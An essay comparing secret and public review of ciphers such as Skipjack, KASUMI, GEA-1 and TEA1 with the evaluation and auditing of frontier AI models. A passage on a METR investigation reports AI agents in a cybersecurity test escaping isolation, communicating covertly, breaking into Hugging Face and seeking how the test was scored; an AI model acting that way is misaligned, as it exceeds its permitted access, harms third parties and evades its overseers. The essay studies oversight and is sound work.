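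The panel based its first conclusion on a comparison with DES. Skipjack's 80-bit keys are 24 bits longer than DES's, so there are 2^24 times as many. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for a search of Skipjack's keys to become as cheap as a search of DES's keys was in 1993. That is reassuring only if DES was hard to break in 1993. Nobody had publicly broken it, and the panel expected nobody to do so for several years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. A similar search for a Skipjack key would still have taken about 17 million times as long.

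The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. According to *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, a note dated 30 June, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) circulated their first observations on 25 June after several hours of work. They soon found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are bit-by-bit comparisons, made it possible to break all 32 rounds in seconds on a personal computer.

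Within a year they had an attack on 31 rounds of the real cipher, Skipjack, using impossible differentials. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis uses differences that appear unusually often, but this method uses ones that can never appear. The attacker undoes the outer rounds with a trial key, and if this produces an impossible difference, the key must be wrong. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, found such a difference across 24 rounds and used it to eliminate most of the possible keys.

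The attack needs at least 2^34 chosen messages and about 2^78 steps, so it is only four times faster than exhaustive search. It does not extend directly to all 32 rounds, because eliminating the wrong keys would take longer than trying every key. Public analysis also produced mistakes. A second group published attacks on as many as 28 rounds, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan found that several of them did not work.

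The panel was therefore right about the full cipher, but the security margin was one round. When KASUMI was published, its known margin was two rounds out of eight. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds Skipjack needed and seen no reason to add more. But the panel's conclusions did not include a figure, so someone who read "no significant risk" in 1993 could not have known whether the margin was one round or fifteen.

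### Did outsiders have grounds for trust at the time?

The experts behind DES and Skipjack turned out to be largely right, but that doesn't mean the public had good reason to believe them beforehand. The government's refusal to explain the DES S-boxes was about equally likely whether it was hiding a trap door or a valuable technique, so the refusal could not help anyone decide which it was.

The Skipjack review gave the public somewhat more evidence, because five named experts might have found a flaw. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find one. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that Skipjack had a hidden flaw. A clean report should reduce that estimate to about 1% if the panel would have caught the flaw nine times out of ten, but only to about 8% if it would have caught it one time in five.

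These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the quality of the search, which is hard to judge when the methods are secret. The Skipjack panel partly solved this problem by describing what it had done and admitting how little time it had. AI evaluators can do the same without publishing dangerous questions, for instance by reporting how long they tested a model and whether they had access to a version without safeguards.

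Two successes are also a very small sample. If closed assessments failed half the time, two in a row would still succeed a quarter of the time. The sample isn't random either. We know about these two because IBM and the US government eventually released the information, and organisations are probably more willing to release information that makes them look good. There is also some bias in the other direction, since researchers who extract a secret cipher are more likely to publicise it if it turns out to be weak. KASUMI's record is mixed, because its designers were wrong about related-key attacks, but nobody has found a practical way to use that weakness against phone calls.

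The success of closed assessment in cryptography may not carry over to AI. By 1993 the NSA had decades of experience with ciphers, and the panel reported that some of Skipjack's building blocks were more than forty years old. The AI Safety Institute has called the testing of advanced AI a "nascent science". Its evaluators may know more than anyone outside, but they have had much less time to learn which of their methods work.

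### Reputation, liability and repeated dealing

People often trust experts whose work they cannot inspect, because the experts have something to lose. The five Skipjack reviewers signed their report, so a trap door discovered later would have embarrassed each of them. KASUMI's outside reviewers had less at stake individually, because 3GPP did not disclose which group made which findings.

An evaluator's reputation is a reason to trust it only if its mistakes would be discovered. If it underestimates a model's hacking ability, attacks may expose the mistake fairly soon. A mistake about biological weapons could remain hidden for years because so few people would try to build them, and in the meantime the evaluator would look as reliable as one that had been right. When even the verdicts are secret, as they may be in the new American programme, the public cannot check them against later events.

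Liability gives a developer a financial reason to be careful even when nobody is watching, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal documents. But courts usually act after the harm, and it may be hard to prove that a particular model contributed to an attack. Damages beyond what a company can pay also add no deterrence, so a developer that a $100 billion judgment would bankrupt has no additional financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster. Government evaluators may face even less pressure, since Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials.

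The prospect of further commissions can also encourage experts to do honest work. SAGE has designed ciphers for several generations of mobile phones, and it could have lost later commissions if a design had been careless. The NSA had a related incentive, because Skipjack came from a family of ciphers suitable for protecting the government's own secrets, and weak techniques would have harmed the government too.

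In AI, however, the evaluator works repeatedly with the same developer, and the public has no part in that relationship. If the developer decides who gets access to its next model, an evaluator has a reason to avoid offending it. A government agency that relies on voluntary cooperation faces some of the same pressure, although it doesn't depend on the developer for income.

These incentives affect how hard experts try and how candid they are, but they cannot make up for a lack of knowledge. SAGE had good reasons to get KASUMI right and still misjudged related-key attacks.

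## The case that trust requires public scrutiny

SAGE's mistake about related keys came to light because people outside SAGE could study KASUMI. Many cryptographers go further and say that nobody should rely on a cipher until outsiders have had years to attack it. They often cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published a list of requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One requirement was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures it, as long as the key stays secret.

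Kerckhoffs's principle has a practical basis. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but everyone who builds or repairs its cipher equipment may learn the design, and changing the design can mean replacing every device.

The principle does not require designers to publish their ciphers. Skipjack's reviewers thought, while that cipher was still secret, that it would survive exposure, and they were right. The case for publication depends on a further claim, that without outside critics nobody can be confident a design would survive exposure. In *All cops are broadcasting*, a study of police radios, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) argue that secrecy hinders academics more than spies. To see a secret cipher legally, an academic has to qualify for access and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which rules out publishing a flaw. A spy can steal the specification from a manufacturer or take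 a radio apart.

Nyberg also argues that trust in a secret design does not last, because outsiders cannot try new methods of attack on it. The method that broke KASUMI in the related-key setting appeared four years after ETSI published the cipher. If the design had stayed secret, academics could not have tested the method on it.

Secrecy slows attackers down and may stop the less capable ones, but the designers cannot know how long the delay will last, and in the meantime users cannot find out what they are relying on. SAGE's record is a good test of the argument because the committee produced several ciphers with different degrees of openness.

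### Three secret ciphers from SAGE

As GSM spread beyond Europe, export controls on its first cipher, A5/1, became a problem, so the network operators asked SAGE for a second cipher, A5/2. SAGE described the work in ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996). SAGE started work in November 1992 and delivered the cipher on 31 March 1993, two months early, because the need had become more urgent. As with KASUMI, one team designed the cipher and another evaluated it.

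The evaluators ran 18 statistical tests. The cipher initially failed one test but passed after the designers changed a parameter. The mathematical analysis found nothing that could lead to "a practical eavesdropping attack". Every member of SAGE declared the cipher suitable for protecting calls, and six national authorities approved its use. SAGE did not publish the full evaluation report and wrote that it never would.

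In 1999 Marc Briceno and colleagues reconstructed A5/2 from an ordinary GSM phone, and other researchers presented a fast attack on it the same year. Barkan, Biham and Keller later found an attack that works without knowing any of the conversation. According to their abstract (forwarded to a mailing list by Young, 2003, *GSM Crack Paper*), the attack needs a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call and finds the key in less than a second on a personal computer. 3GPP prohibited A5/2 in new phones in 2007, 14 years after SAGE approved it.

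SAGE designed GEA-1 in 1998 to protect GPRS, the data service that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption Algorithm* (1998) gives a budget of 429 working days, not far short of KASUMI's 550. GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, and the ETSI committee that set the requirements wanted the cipher to last at least ten years. SAGE's design criteria required it to be generally exportable and as strong as that allowed. Again, SAGE kept the detailed evaluation internal.

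Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette worked out much of GEA-1's structure in 2011 and broke it on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the full design. ETSI banned the cipher from new phones in 2013. A complete public analysis came only after an anonymous source gave the specification to a group of European cryptographers.

*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) explains the weakness. GEA-1 fills three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits from a 64-bit starting value, then combines their outputs to encrypt the data. The first and third registers hold 64 bits between them but can start in only 2^40 different states, 17 million times fewer than the expected total of about 2^64. An attacker can try each one and use a table to check whether the middle register could have produced the rest of the output.

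GEA-1's weakness could in principle have been bad luck. To test this, Beierle and colleagues replaced the wiring of the two registers with random alternatives a million times, and none of the resulting versions came close to losing as much strength. They concluded that the designers had probably hidden the weakness on purpose. They also found a 1998 French decree that relaxed the rules for ciphers an attacker could break in 2^40 trials, which is exactly GEA-1's strength. SAGE has not confirmed this explanation, but a coincidence is hard to believe.

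The third cipher, TEA1, is part of TETRA, an ETSI radio standard used by police forces, railways, pipelines and power companies in more than 100 countries. SAGE designed it in the 1990s, and manufacturers could see it only under a non-disclosure agreement. Meijer and colleagues extracted it from a Motorola radio, whose chip kept the cipher in a protected area. They worked out the key to that area from small differences in how long the chip took to decrypt data.

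Researchers discovered that TEA1 takes an 80-bit key and immediately compresses it to 32 bits. This leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which a gaming graphics card tried in 52 seconds. An eavesdropper needs only to listen, and can also decrypt traffic recorded years earlier.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended the design in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He would not call the reduction a backdoor. He said SAGE had to weaken the cipher because ETSI could not have exported one with an effective strength of 80 bits. He also thought 32 bits was probably enough 25 years earlier. That is doubtful, because in 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key for a different cipher by using about 250 idle computers to test around 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, he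 could have tried every 32-bit key in less than three minutes.

| Cipher | Finished | Full design public | How outsiders got it | Key length | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/2 | 1993 | 1999 | From a phone | 64 bits | Key found in under a second |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2021 | Anonymous source | 64 bits | Strength of 40 bits |
| TEA1 | 1990s | 2023 | From a radio | 80 bits | Strength of 32 bits |
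| KASUMI | 1999 | 2000 | ETSI published it | 128 bits | No practical single-key attack |

Export rules may explain both the weakness and the secrecy of the three secret ciphers, so the pattern does not show that secrecy makes ciphers weak. The rules were strict when SAGE designed those ciphers and were loosening by the time ETSI published KASUMI. SAGE evidently had the skill to design stronger ciphers, since Beierle and colleagues found that GEA-1's output function follows sound design principles.

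Secrecy kept users from learning that TEA1's real strength was 32 bits. Zetter asked Murgatroyd why ETSI had not at least told customers this. He replied that the algorithms were private, and that the existence of several should have made it clear they were not equally secure. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew and could have told their customers. But a power company choosing a radio would have learned much more from the 32-bit figure than from the existence of several algorithms, and ETSI could have published that figure without revealing the design.

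### Deliberate weakness and honest error

Closed assurance can fail because the experts keep quiet about a problem or because they miss it. It is confirmed that experts kept quiet about a problem in TEA1, and they almost certainly did the same with GEA-1. SAGE missed a problem in KASUMI when it expected related-key attacks on the cipher to fail.

A5/2 is harder to classify. Barkan and colleagues describe it as a deliberately weakened cipher, and the need for government approval supports that. But SAGE's members may have believed that nobody could break it in practice. The confidential evaluation report might settle the question, which is another drawback of withholding it.

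Hiring better evaluators would help with honest errors but not with deliberate weaknesses, because evaluators who have agreed to keep quiet will not report them, however skilled they are. To learn about a deliberate weakness, users need somebody who is free to disclose it. According to Murgatroyd, even ETSI's own TETRA group did not know about TEA1's reduced key until SAGE delivered the cipher.

Meijer and colleagues also found unintentional errors in TETRA. A radio encrypts each message with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the time. The same stream must never protect two messages, because anyone who knows one of them can work out the other. But TETRA radios take the time from broadcasts that anybody can fake, so an attacker can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old stream. The researchers did this in their laboratory with a real radio and base station. The flaw affects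 every TETRA cipher, including the strong ones.

Another error is in the login procedure, which combines two values to make an encryption key. If a fake base station can predict a random number chosen by the radio, it can make the two values identical, so that they cancel out and leave a key of all zeros. The public specification contained no warning to manufacturers that the key's security depended on this number. In the Motorola radio, the number was predictable because it came from the device's clock.

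Murgatroyd defended the secret ciphers by arguing that, apart from TEA1's short key, the flaws were in the protocol, which was public. He was right about the clock flaw, but nobody without access to the secret functions could have seen that the login values cancel out.

The clock flaw is still awkward for advocates of openness, because the relevant documents had been public for years and apparently no independent researcher had noticed it. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged people from studying TETRA at all. That is plausible, since researchers prefer systems they can test from end to end, but publication does not guarantee that anyone will look.

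### Does disclosure help attackers?

After Meijer and colleagues broke TEA1, publishing the details was bound to help some attackers. The cipher cannot be repaired without making new radios incompatible with old ones, and switching a network to another cipher means updating or replacing every device. The researchers told the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre in December 2021 and delayed publication for more than a year and a half so that manufacturers could prepare fixes for the other flaws. They also held back one algorithm until the end of 2023.

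Murgatroyd knew of no real attacks on TETRA, but passive eavesdropping leaves no trace. Meijer and colleagues also learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not plan to publish it. If two small groups could find it, an intelligence agency could have done so much earlier.

The disclosure of GEA-1 did little harm because it came so late. Beierle and colleagues cite a survey of 100 operators in which none still used the cipher. Users would have gained more from publication in the early 2000s, when most websites had no encryption of their own and an eavesdropper who knew the secret could have seen nearly everything a GEA-1 user did online.

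Public scrutiny still did some good. All six phones that Beierle and colleagues list, made between 2016 and 2018, supported GEA-1 despite ETSI's ban. This put even customers of operators with better ciphers at risk, because the false-base-station attack on GSM calls can also use GEA-1 as the weak cipher to attack data sessions. After the researchers reported this, the industry added tests to its phone certification to enforce the ban.

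They also broke GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, in about 2^45 steps instead of the 2^64 its key length implies. They found no sign of a deliberate weakness in GEA-2, and the attack is much harder to use than the one on GEA-1 because it requires 1,600 bytes of known data. ETSI has decided that future smartphones should not support GEA-2 either, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021). Other cryptographers soon improved both attacks, including Amzaleg and Dinur in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

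Disclosure does the most harm when a flawed design is already in millions of devices. Before anyone has built the devices, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning about a flaw, and the designers can still remove it. The risk of helping attackers is therefore mainly a reason to publish early.

### ETSI opens the TETRA ciphers

ETSI initially intended to keep its ciphers secret. It had already designed three replacements, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and Murgatroyd told Zetter that these would stay private too because governments strongly recommended it. In answer to her questions, he said that ETSI could publish them anyway and that he did not know why it didn't.

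Zetter's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* recounts that security experts, customers and some of ETSI's own members objected to the secrecy. In October 2023 the roughly 30 organisations involved agreed unanimously to publish all seven ciphers. In its announcement, ETSI (2023) made much the same argument as its critics, that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws "before widespread deployment occurs". The specifications came out in 2024.

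Publication helped resolve a dispute about TEA3, the version for emergency services outside Europe. Meijer and colleagues had noticed something odd in its lookup table, where two inputs give the same output and one possible output never appears. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who assured him it was not a weakness. Zetter objected that they would say so whether or not it was true, and an unnamed cryptographer told her that the table "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor".

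Alich, Askeland and colleagues have since studied the whole cipher in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*. They could not turn the odd table into an attack. More strangely, they found that the part of TEA3 that processes the key repeats itself after about 2^40 steps, when a better design could have gone on for 2^80. For about three-quarters of all keys, this would allow an attack if the number that changes with each piece of data were at least 32 bits long, but it is 29 bits long.

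The government cryptographers therefore seem to have been right that TEA3 is not broken in practice. But its security margin is uncomfortably thin, and their assurance included no information about it. Other cryptographers can now judge that margin.

Openness did not end deliberate weakening. Alich and colleagues report that TEA7, one of the new ciphers, takes a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of only 56 bits, the same as DES. Customers can now find this out before buying.

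Murgatroyd advised users who needed high security to add a second layer of encryption on top of TETRA's own. ETSI's decision to publish did not cover that layer, and in August 2025 Meijer and colleagues reported that one product that provides it reduced its 128-bit key to 56 bits.

### Outside analysis before the final standard

SAGE's newest mobile ciphers received public analysis much earlier. In 2022 ETSI reported that SAGE was working mainly on algorithms with 256-bit keys for 5G, partly to resist future quantum computers, and hoped to finish that November. 3GPP published the specifications in May 2026, and Preuß Mattsson (2026) announced this to other cryptographers in *3GPP Publishes Specifications for New High-Performance 256-Bit Algorithms*.

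The three families are built on the ciphers SNOW 5G, AES-256 and ZUC-256. Preuß Mattsson, who works for the equipment maker Ericsson, writes that the design details were public before the specifications came out, except for how the system forms the starting values for each message.

The designers presented one component, GCM-SST, to an internet standards research group and at the US standards agency NIST. GCM-SST attaches a short tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. If the tag has t bits and an attacker makes v attempts at a forgery, the expected number of successes should be about:

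v / 2^t

With a 64-bit tag, a billion attempts would have roughly a one in 18 billion chance of producing a single forgery.

Lindell, an outsider, observed that this advantage depends on the system rejecting repeated messages. Without that protection, GCM-SST is only as secure as GCM, the older method it is meant to improve on. Inoue and six other outside researchers then proved limits on an attacker's success, both against one key and against many.

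A condition like Lindell's can get lost when somebody reuses a design elsewhere, as happened when SAGE reused KASUMI for GSM. KASUMI's paid reviewers worked in the last weeks before a delivery date, whereas analysts of GCM-SST could work before anyone had a final standard to defend. The algorithms are too new for this to prove they are stronger, and Preuß Mattsson is promoting the design rather than reviewing it. But SAGE and 3GPP have shown they can invite public criticism before a mobile standard is final.

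### Published in full, and still suspicious

A published specification does not deserve trust if nobody explains the choices in it. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006, is the best-known example. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can often work out the keys.

The standard includes two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number gives another point, and this is easy to do, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator uses a secret number r twice. It outputs most of the digits of r × Q, and it uses r × P to set its next secret state. Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then:

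d × (r × Q) = r × P

Someone who knows d can take one output, guess the few missing digits, multiply by d and obtain the generator's next state. From then on they can predict everything the generator produces. Finding d from P and Q is impractical, but whoever chose the points could have started with d and calculated one point from the other.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They accused no one, because the published points look the same whether or not somebody knows d. NIST had not explained where P and Q came from, and it kept the generator in its standard. In 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d.

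Public scrutiny found the problem within about a year, but for six years the critics had no power to make NIST act. Designers can avoid such suspicion by choosing constants that leave no room for a hidden purpose. The constants in KASUMI's key schedule run through the digits 0 to F and back again. This regularity, which one of the cipher's reviewers criticised, makes a trap door in the constants very unlikely.

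Similarly, when a developer publishes an AI safety threshold without explaining the reasons for it, readers cannot tell whether the developer chose that threshold because of the danger or because its next model would fall just below it.

### Open testing of AI models

Some AI researchers want outsiders to be able to test AI models the way cryptanalysts test published ciphers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who include specialists in software security and law, argue that AI lags far behind the software industry in handling reports of flaws. They count unsafe or unreliable behaviour as flaws, as well as security holes. They make three proposals.

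The first is a standard report form, along with rules for researchers' conduct. A useful report identifies the system and version, describes what happened and explains how to reproduce it. These details are especially important for AI models because they can give different answers to the same question and developers update them often.

AI developers should run disclosure programmes that accept reports about all kinds of flaw and protect the people who submit them. Many software companies pay outsiders for finding security holes, but an AI company's programme may exclude harmful answers or biased behaviour. Researchers need protection because testing safeguards often means breaking the terms of service. A researcher who asks a model for dangerous help to see whether it refuses looks much like a criminal, and may lose their account or face a lawsuit. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed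 a safe harbour that would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

The third proposal is a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed. Three months later, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a related system for California. People would use it to report harms that appear after a model's release, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome.

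Researchers also need to be free to publish what they find, because otherwise a developer can ignore it. The usual compromise in software is to tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it produce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November. Even Murgatroyd, while defending secret ciphers, saw nothing wrong with independent reviewers publishing flaws once ETSI had had time to fix them.

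This approach may work better for many AI models than it did for TETRA. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a new safeguard for every user at once, whereas TEA1 is built into radios around the world. The approach works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Public scrutiny is harder for tests of biological and chemical dangers. A researcher can report that a safeguard failed without publishing the model's answer, but other people cannot fully check the claim. Kerckhoffs's distinction between a design and a key offers some help. Developers can treat the questions in a dangerous-knowledge test like a key, keeping them secret and replacing them if they leak, while publishing how they choose the questions, how many attempts they allow and what score would change their decision. The analogy is imperfect because a new key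 takes almost no effort to generate, while experts need months to write a good new set of questions.

Open testing would also cover only some of developers' claims. For example, a safe harbour would let researchers attack the safeguards on the public Claude Fable 5.2, but they could not check Anthropic's judgement about new biological weapons unless the company gave them access to Mythos 5.2.

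## The case for confidential assessment with independent verification

Outsiders who cannot test Mythos 5.2 themselves might still be able to rely on someone who can. Investors who trust a company's accounts never see its ledgers. They rely on an accounting firm that examines the ledgers and signs a public opinion on whether the figures are right. In the Skipjack review, five outsiders similarly examined a secret cipher and published their conclusions.

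Supporters of this approach accept that developers cannot publish everything, but they don't want developers to assess their own work. They would let independent experts see the confidential material, under rules that protect those experts from influence. The idea is sensible, but outside evaluators have so far had much less access than it requires, and most of the rules don't exist yet.

### What a frontier AI audit would involve

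The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most detailed plan. Several contributors work at organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could expect to do such audits, so they have some interest in its success.

By their definition, a frontier AI audit requires an independent outsider to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on extensive but secure access to non-public information. The two can lead to different conclusions. For example, an auditor might verify a developer's claim that it gave its model one attempt at each task in a hacking test, but still conclude that one attempt was too few.

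The auditor would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of the overall risk. Developers run many versions of their models at once, and the public version may be the best behaved. Developers also change settings, so a model that was safe behind a filter may be dangerous when someone loosens that filter. An auditor who checked which traffic Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers covered could have found the gap in their coverage of contractor chats, which an evaluator testing only the public product would have missed.

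Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What could still go unnoticed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
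| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
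| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception, so they would be better at finding an honest error, like SAGE's about related keys, than a weakness the designers were hiding, like TEA1's.

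AAL-4 is for situations where a company or country has strong reasons to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty. In January they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon.

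Auditors would choose their own methods rather than only confirm that the company had followed its own procedures. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would count the refusal against it. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covered, and a major update would suspend or downgrade it until the auditor had reassessed the model.

The audit report would give the scope, including anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. The company could publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that it was fair. This rule would have been useful in December 1999, when SAGE wrote its own one-page summary of the outside reviews of KASUMI and left out one group's doubts.

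### How much access evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. An evaluator with *black-box* access can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes including its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can examine everything and train the model further.

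Deeper access makes it easier to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100). With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator could see after asking once that the answer was possible.

The main drawback is the risk to security. The same probabilities can help someone work out the model's size and structure, which are trade secrets. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and supervised rooms for reading documents.

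They group the options into three access levels:

- AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
- AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a dramatic jump in ability, or a release that depends on the result.

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues intend their access levels to fill the gap. An access level describes what evaluators receive, whereas an assurance level describes how confident readers can be in the conclusion. For example, white-box access for only one afternoon would not provide much assurance.

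Evaluators often get very little time. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. KASUMI's three outside review groups had four weeks and the complete specification, and one still felt rushed.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators worked with the same public products as ordinary users. A few received models early, and some government institutes had also seen models' written reasoning and internal documents. Even limited access can be useful. The British and American institutes found safety problems in pre-release testing, and the developers fixed them.

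Readers often struggle to tell what access an evaluator had, because system cards may omit the methods and sometimes even the evaluator's name. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written a minimum standard, AEF-1, to address this. It covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what they could examine, what they were allowed to publish and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI has also published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers.

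### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail, so it shows what independent access can involve.

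Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

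The original plan was a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the gaps in this data, OpenAI provided a much larger set and invited the team back. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after the extra visits, so two days alone would have produced a much weaker investigation.

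To check whether the larger set was reasonably complete, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. If 5% of the messages had come from missing transcripts, a sample of this size would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). METR concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity, though a small part was missing.

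The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it. METR warns that the models' work was hard to check and that they had much worse judgement than human researchers.

OpenAI's terms restricted the investigation in other ways. METR could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour and the events of June and July. It excluded three questions that someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI after the incident would want answered: whether its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned fixes were adequate.

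OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. But METR kept the right to describe the general terms of the work, and it stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions, except those noted in the text. Readers therefore know much more about what is missing than they would from an ordinary redacted document.

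METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. It acknowledged that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and wrote that this concern had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

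METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it shows that refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the developer still controls access. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers. If outside investigations were routine, an evaluator would have less reason to treat each one as a favour.

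### Technical ways to verify a secret test

Cryptography can help outsiders check some facts about an evaluation without seeing the questions or the model. The simplest tool is a digital fingerprint, or hash. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Before a test begins, the developer could publish:

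fingerprint = H(random number, questions, scoring rules, threshold)

Later, the developer would show an auditor the file, and the auditor would recalculate the fingerprint. If it matched the published one, the developer could not have changed the questions or moved the threshold after seeing the results. The developer could also publish a fingerprint of the results before releasing the model, so that nobody could quietly revise them.

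The random number prevents guessing. If a file contained only a percentage score, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results, as scientists do in many fields. With a fingerprint, an evaluator can register dangerous questions without publishing them.

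A fingerprint does not prove that the model took the test or that the scores are genuine. It also does not stop a developer from preparing several tests and revealing only the most flattering one. If a model had an even chance of passing each of five independent tests, it would pass at least one 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). A public register that numbered every planned test would make such selection much harder.

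Secure hardware can connect a result to a particular model. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that the machine's other software cannot read. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the test, but neither can see what the other loaded, and only the agreed results come out. The chip takes fingerprints of what it has loaded and signs them with a key from its manufacturer. This step, called attestation, lets an outsider confirm which model and test produced the score.

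OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves are also inconvenient because everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware. In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel processors, which let them forge attestations. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer that owns its servers already has. Attestation therefore offers better protection against mistakes and outside hackers than against a developer determined to cheat.

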